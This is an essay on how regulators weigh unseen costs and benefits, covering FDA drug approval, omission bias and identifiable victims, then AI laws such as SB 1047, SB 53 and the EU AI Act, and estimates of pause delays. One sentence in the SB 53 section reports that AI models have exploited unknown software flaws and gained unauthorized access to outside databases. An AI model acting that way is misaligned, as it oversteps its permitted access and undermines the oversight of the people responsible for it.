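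Montazerhodjat and Lo's most questionable assumption, that half of the drugs entering these trials are effective, works in the other direction. Under that assumption, a 27.9 percent standard would make about 22 percent of approved pancreatic cancer drugs ineffective. If only one drug in ten were effective, the share would be about 72 percent, and the best standard would be stricter. Evidence from earlier trials could replace this assumption. In 2026, the FDA issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which can combine such evidence with new results. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), companies that use this flexibility must do more to show in advance that their design is sound.

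## Why people and institutions weigh lost benefits and averted harms unequally

A cost-benefit analysis counts a death caused by an approved medicine the same as a death that an unapproved one would have prevented. Officials and voters often treat the two differently, and which one they give more weight depends partly on what the law allows by default. Companies can't sell a new medicine until the FDA approves it, so the agency acts by granting permission. Truck makers can leave out speed limiters until an agency requires them, so that agency acts by imposing a restriction. If people blame officials more for what they do than for what they fail to do, drug approval will be too cautious and other regulation too weak.

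| Legal default | How the regulator acts | Losses people tend to blame on the regulator | Losses people tend to overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Banned until approved (medicines)** | By allowing a product | Injuries from approved drugs | Deaths among patients who were waiting |
| **Allowed until restricted (trucks, leaded petrol)** | By restricting a product | Higher prices and closed firms | Deaths that a rule would have prevented |

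The second row can change after a well-publicised disaster, when people blame officials for not having acted sooner.

### Omission bias

*Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm from an action as worse than equal harm from inaction. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked people to imagine a flu that kills 10 in every 10,000 young children, and a vaccine that prevents it but sometimes kills. Participants said how many deaths per 10,000 vaccinated children they would accept. To minimize deaths, they should have accepted any number below 10. The average answer was about 5.5 for their own child and 5.8 for a law requiring vaccination. Someone who stopped at 5.5 would refuse a vaccine that kills 7, and 3 more children in every 10,000 would die as a result.

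In one variation, vaccinated children died because the vaccine sometimes failed to prevent the flu. Participants then accepted about 7 deaths, apparently because the vaccine was no longer the cause. In another, they learned that 1 child in 100 was susceptible to the side effects and that no test was available to identify these children. Although the average risk was the same, they then accepted only about 4.5 deaths because they did not know which children were susceptible.

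The experiment was small, with about 20 participants. Ritov and Baron write that most people in their studies showed no bias, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.5 unless the others accepted almost no vaccine deaths. They add that people can show the opposite bias when the decision maker holds a position of responsibility, as a regulator does.

Connolly and Reb challenged this line of research in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*. In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) summarize the objections that vaccination involves other strong moral beliefs and that trading off probabilities is harder than simply choosing whether to vaccinate. Critics also doubted that the bias would appear if each person saw only one version of a scenario.

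Jamison and colleagues repeated a classic experiment with 313 Americans, showing each participant only one version. In one scenario, a tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to a salad dressing. He either recommends it or says nothing while the opponent orders it. Across two such scenarios, participants judged the harmful action more immoral than the harmful omission by about 0.46 standard deviations. They also thought the person who acted had intended the harm more, so part of the gap may reflect a difference in how they understood the two cases.

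The meta-analysis *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* combined 21 samples and found an average omission bias of 0.45 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.14 to 0.77), though there were some signs of publication bias. The effect was larger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. So even an official without omission bias may avoid acting, because other people will judge the result.

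People can earn extra credit when their actions turn out well, which might balance the blame they get when their actions turn out badly. Baron and Ritov found in *Reference points and omission bias* that the gap between actions and omissions shrank or reversed when the outcome was the better one. But a regulator whose rule prevents deaths may get little credit, because nobody can see which deaths it prevented.

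The law can create a similar imbalance. Ritov and Baron point out that American manufacturers are liable for harm from products they make, but not for harm that results from deciding not to make one. The vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus caused a serious permanent injury in about 1 in 310,000 doses, far less harm than whooping cough alone had done. In 1987 its only US manufacturer was setting aside 70 percent of the price to cover legal claims. If the company had stopped making the vaccine, children left unprotected could not have sued it.

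### Identifiable victims

*Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a widespread belief that society spends more to save identified victims than to save equal numbers of statistical ones. This effect could distort regulation in either direction. A patient injured by an approved drug can be identified, unlike the patients whom a rejected drug would have saved. But when an agency proposes a speed cap, the owner of a small trucking firm can testify about the business he expects to lose, while the motorists whom the cap would save can't testify because nobody knows who they are.

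*Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) found that people gave more when the recipient had already been chosen, even if they learned nothing about that person. In a later and better-known experiment, donors gave more after reading about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, than after reading statistics about hunger among millions.

That result has not held up well. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the Rokia experiment, and that attempt found an effect of almost exactly zero. Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, cites a meta-analysis of 41 effects that found an average effect of only 0.10 standard deviations for single victims and about zero for groups. A reanalysis suggested that publication bias may have inflated even this estimate.

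Victims of delay can go unnoticed because their families don't know that a drug could have saved them, even if the public would have sympathised. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an essay critical of the agency, gives the example of a hypothetical boy, Tommy. If a new drug kills him, reporters interview his parents. If he dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents probably never hear of the drug, so they can't complain about the delay.

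### Approving and refusing medicines

In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) argue that the FDA gives too much weight to the harm it causes by approving drugs. Suppose a drug has a chance i of saving a patient who would otherwise die and a chance r of killing one who would otherwise live. Its value is

i − w × r

where w is the weight on deaths that the drug causes. If w is 1, the regulator approves every drug that saves more people than it kills. If w is 1.5, the regulator rejects a drug that would save 14 patients in 100 and kill 10, although approving it would leave 4 more alive.

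They argue that the agency is also too wary of uncertain risks. In an earlier survey, Viscusi asked 91 state judges to imagine running a drug company and choosing between two products that worked equally well. The old one was known to kill 1 patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was 1 in 150,000, but some scientists thought the risk could be as high as 1 in 50,000. Among 3 million patients, the old drug would kill 30 on average and the new one 20, yet 57 percent of the judges chose the old drug. Most of them said the uncertain drug would expose the company to greater liability if a patient died. They may have been right, in which case the problem lies in how courts assign blame.

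Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that uncertainty can even be an advantage if patients can switch treatments. If an old treatment works half the time and a new one has an unknown success rate anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, a patient who uses the old treatment for two periods can expect one healthy period. A patient who starts with the new treatment and switches if it fails can expect about 1.08 healthy periods, because an early success suggests that the new treatment works more than half the time. What doctors learn this way also helps later patients.

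The evidence that the FDA itself has these biases is mostly testimony. Henry Miller, a former FDA official, led the team that reviewed genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s. He recalls that the team was ready to recommend approval after four months, at a time when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective, but refused to sign because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. FDA officials on a training course told Viscusi and Zeckhauser that they did not want to be responsible for the next thalidomide.

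These stories are good evidence that some officials feared blame, but we can't work out the value of w from them. Viscusi and Zeckhauser acknowledge that outsiders can't easily observe how the FDA balances safety against benefits, and that its "conservatism biases with respect to pharmaceuticals are not well documented".

Critics sometimes call the patients who died waiting for good drugs an "invisible graveyard". Measuring the net harm from caution would require estimating those deaths and subtracting the deaths that slower review prevented by keeping bad drugs off the market. The essay about Tommy suggests that faster approval might cause hundreds of deaths and prevent thousands, but these numbers are illustrative.

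The FDA also reviews drugs much faster than it did during the years of the drug lag. Viscusi and Zeckhauser report that the median review fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 in 2003 for standard drugs, and from 14 months to about 6 for priority drugs. In 1992, companies began paying fees that funded more reviewers. The share of new American drugs approved first in the United States rose from 28 percent before the fees to 50 percent after further reforms in 1997.

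If the essay is right that the rate of withdrawals did not rise, much of the earlier delay had added little safety. But withdrawals are a crude measure of safety. Viscusi and Zeckhauser also cite research by Olson, who found that drugs with longer reviews caused fewer adverse reactions, so there was probably some trade-off between speed and safety.

The FDA sometimes approves drugs that turn out to be harmful. Of 548 new drugs approved from 1975 to 1999, 45 later received the agency's strongest warning and 16 were withdrawn from the market. An agency that put avoiding harmful approvals above everything else would have approved fewer of these drugs. The FDA could still be too cautious, because some approvals will turn out badly even under the best possible policy. Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that an agency that never has to withdraw a drug is almost certainly too strict.

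Pressure from patients can also lead regulators to give lost benefits more weight. On October 11, 1988, AIDS activists protested at the FDA, and two weeks later the agency announced a faster process for HIV drugs. These patients knew which drugs they were waiting for. In *The FDA's Dr. Nos*, Cohrssen and Miller (2016) present eteplirsen, a drug for muscular dystrophy, as one held back by the agency's caution. But the FDA approved it in September 2016, after a long campaign by patients' families.

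### Voters and successful prevention

Elections can also discourage officials from preventing harm. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared data on American natural disasters, government spending and election returns. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. They also estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. That estimate is based on past spending, and a much larger programme might prevent less damage per dollar.

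Recent surveys suggest that voters do value prevention. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports support for it in both opinion surveys and votes on disaster-related issues. In a 2023 survey it describes, voters divided $100 million between disaster relief and preparedness. The median answer was 52 percent for relief and 48 percent for preparedness, a far larger share for preparedness than the United States spends. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, a survey experiment with the public and state legislators, also found that the public was equally interested in relief and preparedness.

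These findings fit the election results if voters want preparedness but don't notice who provides it. Relief money arrives soon after a storm that everyone remembers. If a government strengthens a flood wall and the wall holds eight years later, few people will think of the officials who paid for the work.

Successful prevention can also look like a false alarm. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a city's dams have a dangerous flaw. If they do, and the city does nothing, there is an 80 percent chance that one will fail within ten years. After ten quiet years without repairs, the chance that the flaw was real falls to

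(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17 percent.

If the city had instead made repairs that removed the danger completely, no dam would have failed whether or not the flaw was real. Ten years without a failure would then be no evidence either way, and the chance that the flaw was real would still be 50 percent. A voter who forgets about the repairs will put that chance at 17 percent and conclude that the city probably wasted its money.

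An agency can take credit for preventing a disaster that was never going to happen. If a dam holds after it is repaired, an analyst needs other evidence to tell whether the repair prevented a failure, such as cracks that the repair crews found or failures in similar dams that nobody repaired.

### Who pays for the evidence

Suppose a rule would cost each of ten companies $10 million a year and give each of 50 million people a benefit worth $4 a year. The total benefit is $200 million a year, twice the cost. Each company has good reason to spend $1 million on a study that might help defeat the rule, but nobody would spend that much to protect a $4 benefit. Unless a government, university or charity pays for research on the benefits, the published evidence will cover the costs in much more detail.

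The industry-funded research on leaded petrol fits this pattern. Such research can be accurate, but the company decides which questions to pay for.

The people who bear a rule's unseen costs may be just as scattered. Consumers don't lobby for products they have never heard of, and companies that were never founded can't commission studies. Existing companies may even support a rule that hurts their rivals. For example, part of the trucking industry requested the speed cap, which could have shifted business to larger companies.

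Even a company with a lot at stake may keep quiet about a regulatory delay. Cohrssen and Miller write that drug manufacturers hesitate to antagonize the FDA by complaining, since they will need its approval again. The companies best placed to measure the cost of a delay may therefore not publish what they know.

Timing also affects what gets measured. Compliance costs appear in company accounts within a year, but a pollutant may take decades to cause disease. Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year from the start and averts $300 million of harm a year beginning in year 16. After ten years, it will have $1 billion in costs and no benefits. After 30 years, before discounting, it will have $3 billion in costs and $4.5 billion in benefits. An early review can also miss unseen costs, because the effects of discouraging new products build up slowly.

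### When unequal weights are defensible

Some reasons for treating the two sides differently are sound. An irreversible loss can deserve more weight than one that a later decision could undo. It also matters whether people consented to the risk. Old people living near a racetrack never agreed to breathe lead, whereas the drivers accepted the risk of a crash.

An example from Viscusi and Zeckhauser shows how consent can conflict with the best total outcome. Two patients have the same illness. An existing drug gives each of them a result worth 70 points, and a new one is equally likely to give 58 or 80, an average of 69. If one patient tries the new drug first, the other can see the result and choose the better drug, for an expected 75. The patients' average rises from 70 to 72, but the first patient expects to lose a point for the other's benefit. Medical ethics requires doctors to give each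 patient the best treatment for that patient, so a doctor may not impose this loss.

Fairness depends on who bears each risk. Ritov and Baron consider a choice between killing 5 people and letting 10 die, with all the victims drawn at random from the same population. Everyone in that population is safer if the decision maker acts, so everyone should want that. The same reasoning applies to the vaccine, because the same child faces both risks. Ritov and Baron also describe a hurricane that could be seeded, which would reduce the total damage but shift some of it to different people. They treat reluctance to seed it as omission bias, but those people have a legitimate complaint, since the action makes them worse off.

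Many moral philosophers also think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, even when the intentions and results are the same. On this view, a surgeon may not kill one healthy person to provide organs for five patients. Ritov and Baron object that defenders of this view rely on intuitions about particular cases, which are what is in dispute. But the view that only outcomes matter also depends on moral intuitions, so this objection does not settle the question.

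Even if the distinction between doing harm and allowing it is sound, it does not always justify what omission bias leads people to do. When the FDA refuses a drug, it stops a willing patient from buying it from a willing seller, whereas approval only allows the sale. Someone who thinks doing harm is worse therefore has a reason to worry more about wrongful refusals than about wrongful approvals. With leaded petrol, the company did the harm and the government allowed it, but a government that has taken on the job of protecting public health has a stronger duty to act than a bystander.

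Anyone who relies on such reasons should state them and apply them consistently. For example, an official who counts a death caused by an approved drug as 1.5 deaths should explain why, and use the same weight for the next drug unless something relevant has changed.

### The swap test

Restating a claim with the two sides swapped and asking for the same evidence can reveal an unjustified imbalance. Wording alone can affect people's judgments. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a meta-analysis of 146 experiments, found that positive or negative wording shifted moral judgments by 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after correcting for publication bias.

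| Claim | The same claim with the sides swapped | Evidence that both need |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has proved that this fuel is harmful, so it should stay on sale. | Nobody has proved that banning this fuel is harmful, so the ban should stay. | The likely harm with and without a ban |
| This rule will destroy products that nobody will ever see. | The lack of this rule is killing people whom nobody can identify. | An estimated number and the baseline behind it |
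| Nothing has gone wrong since the rule began, so it works. | Nothing went wrong before the rule began, so nobody needs it. | How often things go wrong without such a rule |
| Thousands of patients died waiting for good drugs. | Slow reviews saved thousands of patients from bad drugs. | Both numbers, for the same drugs and years |

Swapping the default also helps separate a view about a rule from a preference for action or inaction. An interviewer can ask someone whether the government should require speed limiters on trucks, and then whether it should cancel the rule if limiters were due to become compulsory next month. Someone who answers no to both prefers inaction, whichever outcome it produces, and someone who answers yes to both prefers action. Anyone who gives one yes and one no has a consistent view about limiters.

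In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI models in this way on 218 moral dilemmas. In one, a friend is ready to euthanize a badly injured deer and either waits for an instruction or will go ahead unless told to stop. Depending on the model, the answer was no to both versions, choosing not to intervene either time, in 6 to 55 percent of the dilemmas. The model with the lowest rate, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was often inconsistent in the other direction, answering yes to both in 23 percent. These rates may not apply to current systems, because Lee and colleagues chose dilemmas likely to reveal omission bias and the models were mostly small or old. Still, anyone who asks an AI model to assess a rule can easily check for this inconsistency by asking the question both ways.

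A person can fail the swap test for a good reason. If a chemical stays in the soil for centuries, someone might demand more evidence of safety before allowing it than evidence of harm before banning it, because a ban is easier to reverse. They should then accept less evidence of safety for a chemical that breaks down within a week.

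## How missing rules are estimated and argued over in AI policy

Most arguments about AI laws concern rules that no government has enacted or that are too recent to have much of a record. California's governor, for example, vetoed a famous AI bill in 2024 and signed a weaker one a year later.

### The bill that California vetoed

SB 1047 would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and needed more than 10²⁶ calculations. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year from 2026. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. If a violation caused harm, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of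 the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations.

OpenAI told the sponsor that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that developers would stop sharing their models openly if they could be liable for how others used them, which would hurt universities and small companies. On the other side, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and more than a hundred employees of AI companies feared that models might soon help people make biological weapons or attack power grids. Anthropic, which had asked for changes and got some, thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs but was not certain.

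Both sides mostly described effects without estimating their size. No one can weigh a prediction that companies will leave the state against a prediction that attacks will become easier without estimating how many companies would leave and how much the bill would reduce the risk.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it selected models by their size and cost, although smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI was developing. If he was right about small models, the bill would have prevented less harm than its supporters expected.

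### What came instead

Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a successor, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. According to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, the law defines a catastrophic risk as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that industry lobbying weakened the law and that safety and liability provisions were dropped. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, whereas under SB 1047 the developer of a model that took $500 million of computing power to train could have been fined $50 million for a first violation.

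New York enacted its own law in December 2025 and then amended it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the changes aligned it neatly with California's. Illinois followed in mid-2026 and added independent audits. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compares the three laws and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

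An estimate of the veto's harm should include these laws in its baseline. From 2026, the alternative to SB 1047 was a set of weaker laws, so the veto's lasting effect is limited to the provisions that nobody brought back, mainly the duty of care, the shutdown requirement and the larger fines. The veto may only have delayed audits, since Californians also benefit when Illinois law leads to an audit of the models they use.

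The weaker laws may have little effect. Brookings points out that much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies already claimed to follow. If a company did follow them, it has little to change, so the law adds little to its costs or to the safety of its models. The law matters more for companies that had exaggerated their precautions or would have dropped them under competitive pressure.

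Neither side's predictions have been properly tested. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) writes that AI made striking advances in mathematics and coding in the year after SB 53 passed. But opponents of SB 1047 can reply that they objected most to its liability provisions, which SB 53 left out. Ziosi also notes that risks once thought hypothetical are now documented. Models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Blaming the veto for any of these incidents would require showing that an audit or a duty of care would have prevented it.

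### Three federal bills

By December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals to consider. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they would require:

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main requirement |
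|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| **MONITOR Act** | Independent organisations | Approval before a model's release |
| **SAFE AI Act (draft)** | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards, liability for models' unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The baseline for these bills is unusually hard to define. Hashim and colleagues observe that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. An analyst who compares the bill with unrestricted releases will overstate both its benefits and its costs. The fair comparison is with the current informal approval process. Because the next administration could abandon that process, most of the bill's effect may come after 2028.

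The baseline also depends on state laws. An earlier federal draft, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would have overridden them. Its net effect would have been what it added minus what the state laws would have achieved, which could be negative. None of the December bills would override stronger state laws, so estimates of their effects don't need this subtraction.

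Whether the SAFE AI Act averts much harm could depend on when it takes effect. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would take effect in July 2028. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, expect AI that can replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). If they are right, the emergency powers would be almost the only part of the bill in force during the period they worry about most.

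### The €31 billion estimate

The best-known cost estimate for an AI law dates from July 2021, three months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, calculated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 percent. It took an extra compliance cost of 17 percent from a study prepared for the Commission and applied it to projected spending on AI.

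Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies who had worked on that study objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the 17 percent applied only to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They expected these to make up 5 to 15 percent of the total. The figure also assumed that companies were not already doing any of the required work. If high-risk systems accounted for a tenth of the spending, the same method would give a cost of about €3 billion, or about €1.5 billion if companies were also already doing half of the work.

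The rebuttal is right about compliance costs, but a compliance estimate leaves out both the harm the Act prevents and the products that companies never launch, which were the main cost in the study of apps lost to GDPR. The figure also can't serve as an estimate for the law now in force, because it covers the 2021 proposal, and legislators later added rules for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots.

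### Fines that nobody has paid

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which is affiliated with the Center for Data Innovation, returned to the subject in September 2026. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, Nagrath (2026) argues that American companies will bear most of the Act's costs because they dominate the European market. American chatbots, for example, receive more than 95 percent of European chatbot traffic.

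The argument relies heavily on maximum fines, which can reach 7 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. Microsoft's revenue was $281.7 billion in fiscal 2025, so its maximum fine would be $19.7 billion, more than the $13 billion its AI business was expected to earn. But the 7 percent rate applies to banned uses such as social scoring. The maximum for general-purpose models is 3 percent, or about $8.5 billion for Microsoft. The expected cost also depends on how likely a fine is. If Microsoft had a 1 percent chance each year of paying a tenth of the higher maximum, its expected annual cost would be about $20 million.

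Nagrath gives no total for compliance costs and no estimate of what American companies would have invested without the Act. Her market-share figures show who would pay, but the companies with most of the sales also have the most revenue over which to spread a fixed cost. A Chinese company seeking European customers would have to meet the same rules.

Claims about state laws have a similar gap. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, warned in a press release that inconsistent state rules can raise compliance costs, but gave no figure (CCIA, 2026). In the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), the economist Patrick McLaughlin calls this the "50-state tollbooth problem", comparing it to the many tolls that medieval shippers paid along the Rhine.

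How much fifty laws would cost depends on how similar they are. Suppose one state's law costs a developer $5 million a year. Fifty unrelated laws at that cost would total $250 million a year. If the laws were similar, and each one after the first added only $500,000 of paperwork, the total would be $29.5 million. For frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, the second case is closer so far. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* finds that the laws of California, New York and Illinois share their scope, definitions and core obligations. State laws on chatbots, hiring and digital replicas vary more, so the trade group's complaint is stronger there.

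### Banning Chinese models

An August 2026 estimate put the cost of a US ban on Chinese AI models at up to $12 billion a year. Most of these models are *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download and run them. The United States had no blanket ban on them at the end of July, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026).

Any such estimate depends on how much American companies use the models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that this use is already widespread but difficult to track. The method used to value voice mail starts from prices and quantities, but a free download produces no sale, so one of those inputs is missing.

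The result also depends on what users would do after a ban. Suppose that companies spend $2 billion a year running Chinese models and that the American substitutes cost five times as much. If companies kept up all their work, they would pay $8 billion more. But some of that work is worth doing only when it is cheap. With a price elasticity of −1, the loss is

$2 billion × ln(5) ≈ $3.2 billion,

which is 60 percent lower. A good, cheap American model would reduce it further. The committee concludes that the United States lacks a competitive alternative and recommends building one, so the cost of a ban next year could be very different from the cost in 2030.

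American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, cites a larger figure from a study that put the savings from a shift to open models at $24.8 billion in 2025. That figure covers open models from every country and includes savings that companies could have made but didn't, whereas a ban on Chinese models would remove only the savings that companies get, or would come to get, from those models.

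The committee points to the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE to show the cost of acting late. A House committee warned about their equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and taxpayers later spent billions of dollars to remove it. The comparison is reasonable for models built into infrastructure, but companies can replace most software more easily than radio towers.

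In one security evaluation reported by TechRepublic, a DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. A ban on commercial use would do little about this danger, since criminals could still download the model. The ban would do more to prevent hidden faults in software that American companies rely on, but the 94 percent figure does not measure such faults.

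### How many days a delay buys

On the harm side, the most precise numbers in AI policy concern time. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The AI Futures Project modelled a six-week delay and estimated that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only 2 to 3 days later, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

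A six-week wait delays the company by only a few days because its other research continues. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Forecasters have estimated the effects of these waits and of a limit on computing power.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
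|---|---|---|---|
| **Six-week pause in pretraining** | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| **14-day wait for every model** | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| **14-day wait for every model** | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| **60- to 90-day wait for every model** | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
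| **60- to 90-day wait for every model** | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, report that in the same group's model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The total delay can exceed the wait because the rule applies to one model after another, and each delay slows the research that produces the next. The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on the computing power used to improve capabilities, starting in January 2027, would gain a year.

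The agreement among these figures is weak evidence that they are right, because Gould and Bostock use the AI Futures Project's model and Larsen and Dean wrote for the project's website. The model assumes that AI's judgment about which research will prove useful in practice improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. A variant described by ronbodkin (2026) in *AI Takeoff* assumes 0.5, on the grounds that such judgment is hard to train. That change alone moves the predicted arrival of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029.

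That 20-month gap is far larger than almost any delay in the estimates above, but the estimates still have some value. A delay is the difference between two simulated dates, so an error that moves both dates equally cancels out. An error in how strongly better AI speeds up research does not cancel, because that feedback determines how much a small delay grows.

None of the figures is an estimate of averted harm. A few extra days help only if somebody uses them to make AI safer, and they also postpone AI's benefits. Suppose that advanced AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine. A 3-day delay would then lead to about 8,200 deaths, and to offset them it would have to reduce the chance that AI kills all 8.2 billion people by about one in a million. A 126-day delay would have to reduce it by about 1 in 24,000. Someone who counts future generations would accept a much smaller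 reduction.

Lifland favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and negotiating an international slowdown, so a small estimate supports his case for doing more, but it would equally support the view that voluntary pauses are pointless. The estimate also does not cover what other developers would do, and Lifland himself doubts that a slowdown in the United States alone could last long enough, because its lead over China is so short.

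### Where comparison groups exist

Researchers have done little causal work on AI laws. The closest studies examine Italy's month-long ban on a single product, ChatGPT, rather than a lasting rule. Researchers could get better evidence on laws that cover particular uses of AI.

Hiring is a good example. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and has required them to tell people when they use it in hiring. Researchers could compare Illinois with Indiana, and employers that use screening software with employers that don't. Suppose that the time needed to fill a vacancy rises by 4 days among Illinois employers with the software and by 1 day among the others. In Indiana it rises by 1 day with the software and not at all without it. The estimated effect of the law is

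(4 − 1) − (1 − 0) = 2 days.

This calculation removes the effect of anything that affected all Illinois employers, such as a strong local economy, and anything that affected all users of the software, such as a bad update. Researchers could measure the benefit by applying the same calculation to the share of older or Black applicants who get interviews. One weakness is that a national employer may change its software in every state at once, which would affect Indiana too and make the estimate too small. Another is that employers had more than a year's notice.

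Researchers would also have to check compliance. New York City has required audits of some hiring software since 2023. Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Because the law lets employers decide whether their software is covered, the researchers could not tell who was breaking it. If hiring in the city turned out not to have changed, that would be evidence about the effect of this law as enforced, but very little evidence about the effect of audits.

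Rules for frontier developers don't allow such a comparison between states. Suppose SB 53 leads a company to fix a flaw that would otherwise have allowed ten cyberattacks in every state. Attacks fall by ten in both California and Nevada, so the difference-in-differences estimate is zero. The worst harms, such as an epidemic caused by an engineered virus, would also spread far beyond the state where they began.

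For the same reason, a state without such a law may lose very little by not having one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and KPMG (2026) suggests that the existing laws could become a national standard in practice. If they do, people in Michigan already get most of the benefit, and adding Michigan's law could have almost no effect even if the first three laws are very valuable.

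Comparing companies instead of states doesn't solve the problem. Nagrath cites a count of only 12 developers worldwide that have probably trained a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the California law's threshold is ten times higher. The large companies the law doesn't cover are mostly those that don't operate in the United States, and they differ from the covered companies in many other ways.

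Sudden interruptions may help researchers estimate the costs of regulation. In June 2026 the US government banned two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos (Fortune, 2026). *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the company had to halt its activities for two weeks and then received limited permission to release one model. Researchers could compare programmers who had relied on Anthropic's models with similar programmers who used a rival's. They could then estimate the cost of briefly losing a model while close substitutes were available, which is probably much less than the cost of a rule that held back every company.

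The effect of a later ban on DeepSeek is harder to estimate. The ban applies to government agencies, but it may also influence which models software firms and cloud providers choose, according to The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026). If so, using private companies as the comparison group would understate the ban's effect.

A regulator could create the missing comparison for frontier safety rules itself. If 12 developers each published 20 commitments that an auditor could check, the regulator could pick half of the 240 at random for close inspection, without saying which, and later compare how many in each half the developers had kept after the first round of findings. This would show whether inspection changes behaviour. Estimating how much a kept commitment reduces the chance of a disaster would still require a model of how accidents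 happen.

### Lost cures and unseen disasters

People on both sides of the AI debate say their opponents ignore unseen losses. In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Frazier and Thierer argue that costly state rules will hold back "life-enriching innovations". The investor Marc Andreessen went further in 2023, calling deaths that a suppressed AI could have prevented a form of murder.

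Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell make the opposite complaint in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They accept that evidence is essential but argue that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are new or hard to study. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years. Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, and list 15 goals for such rules.

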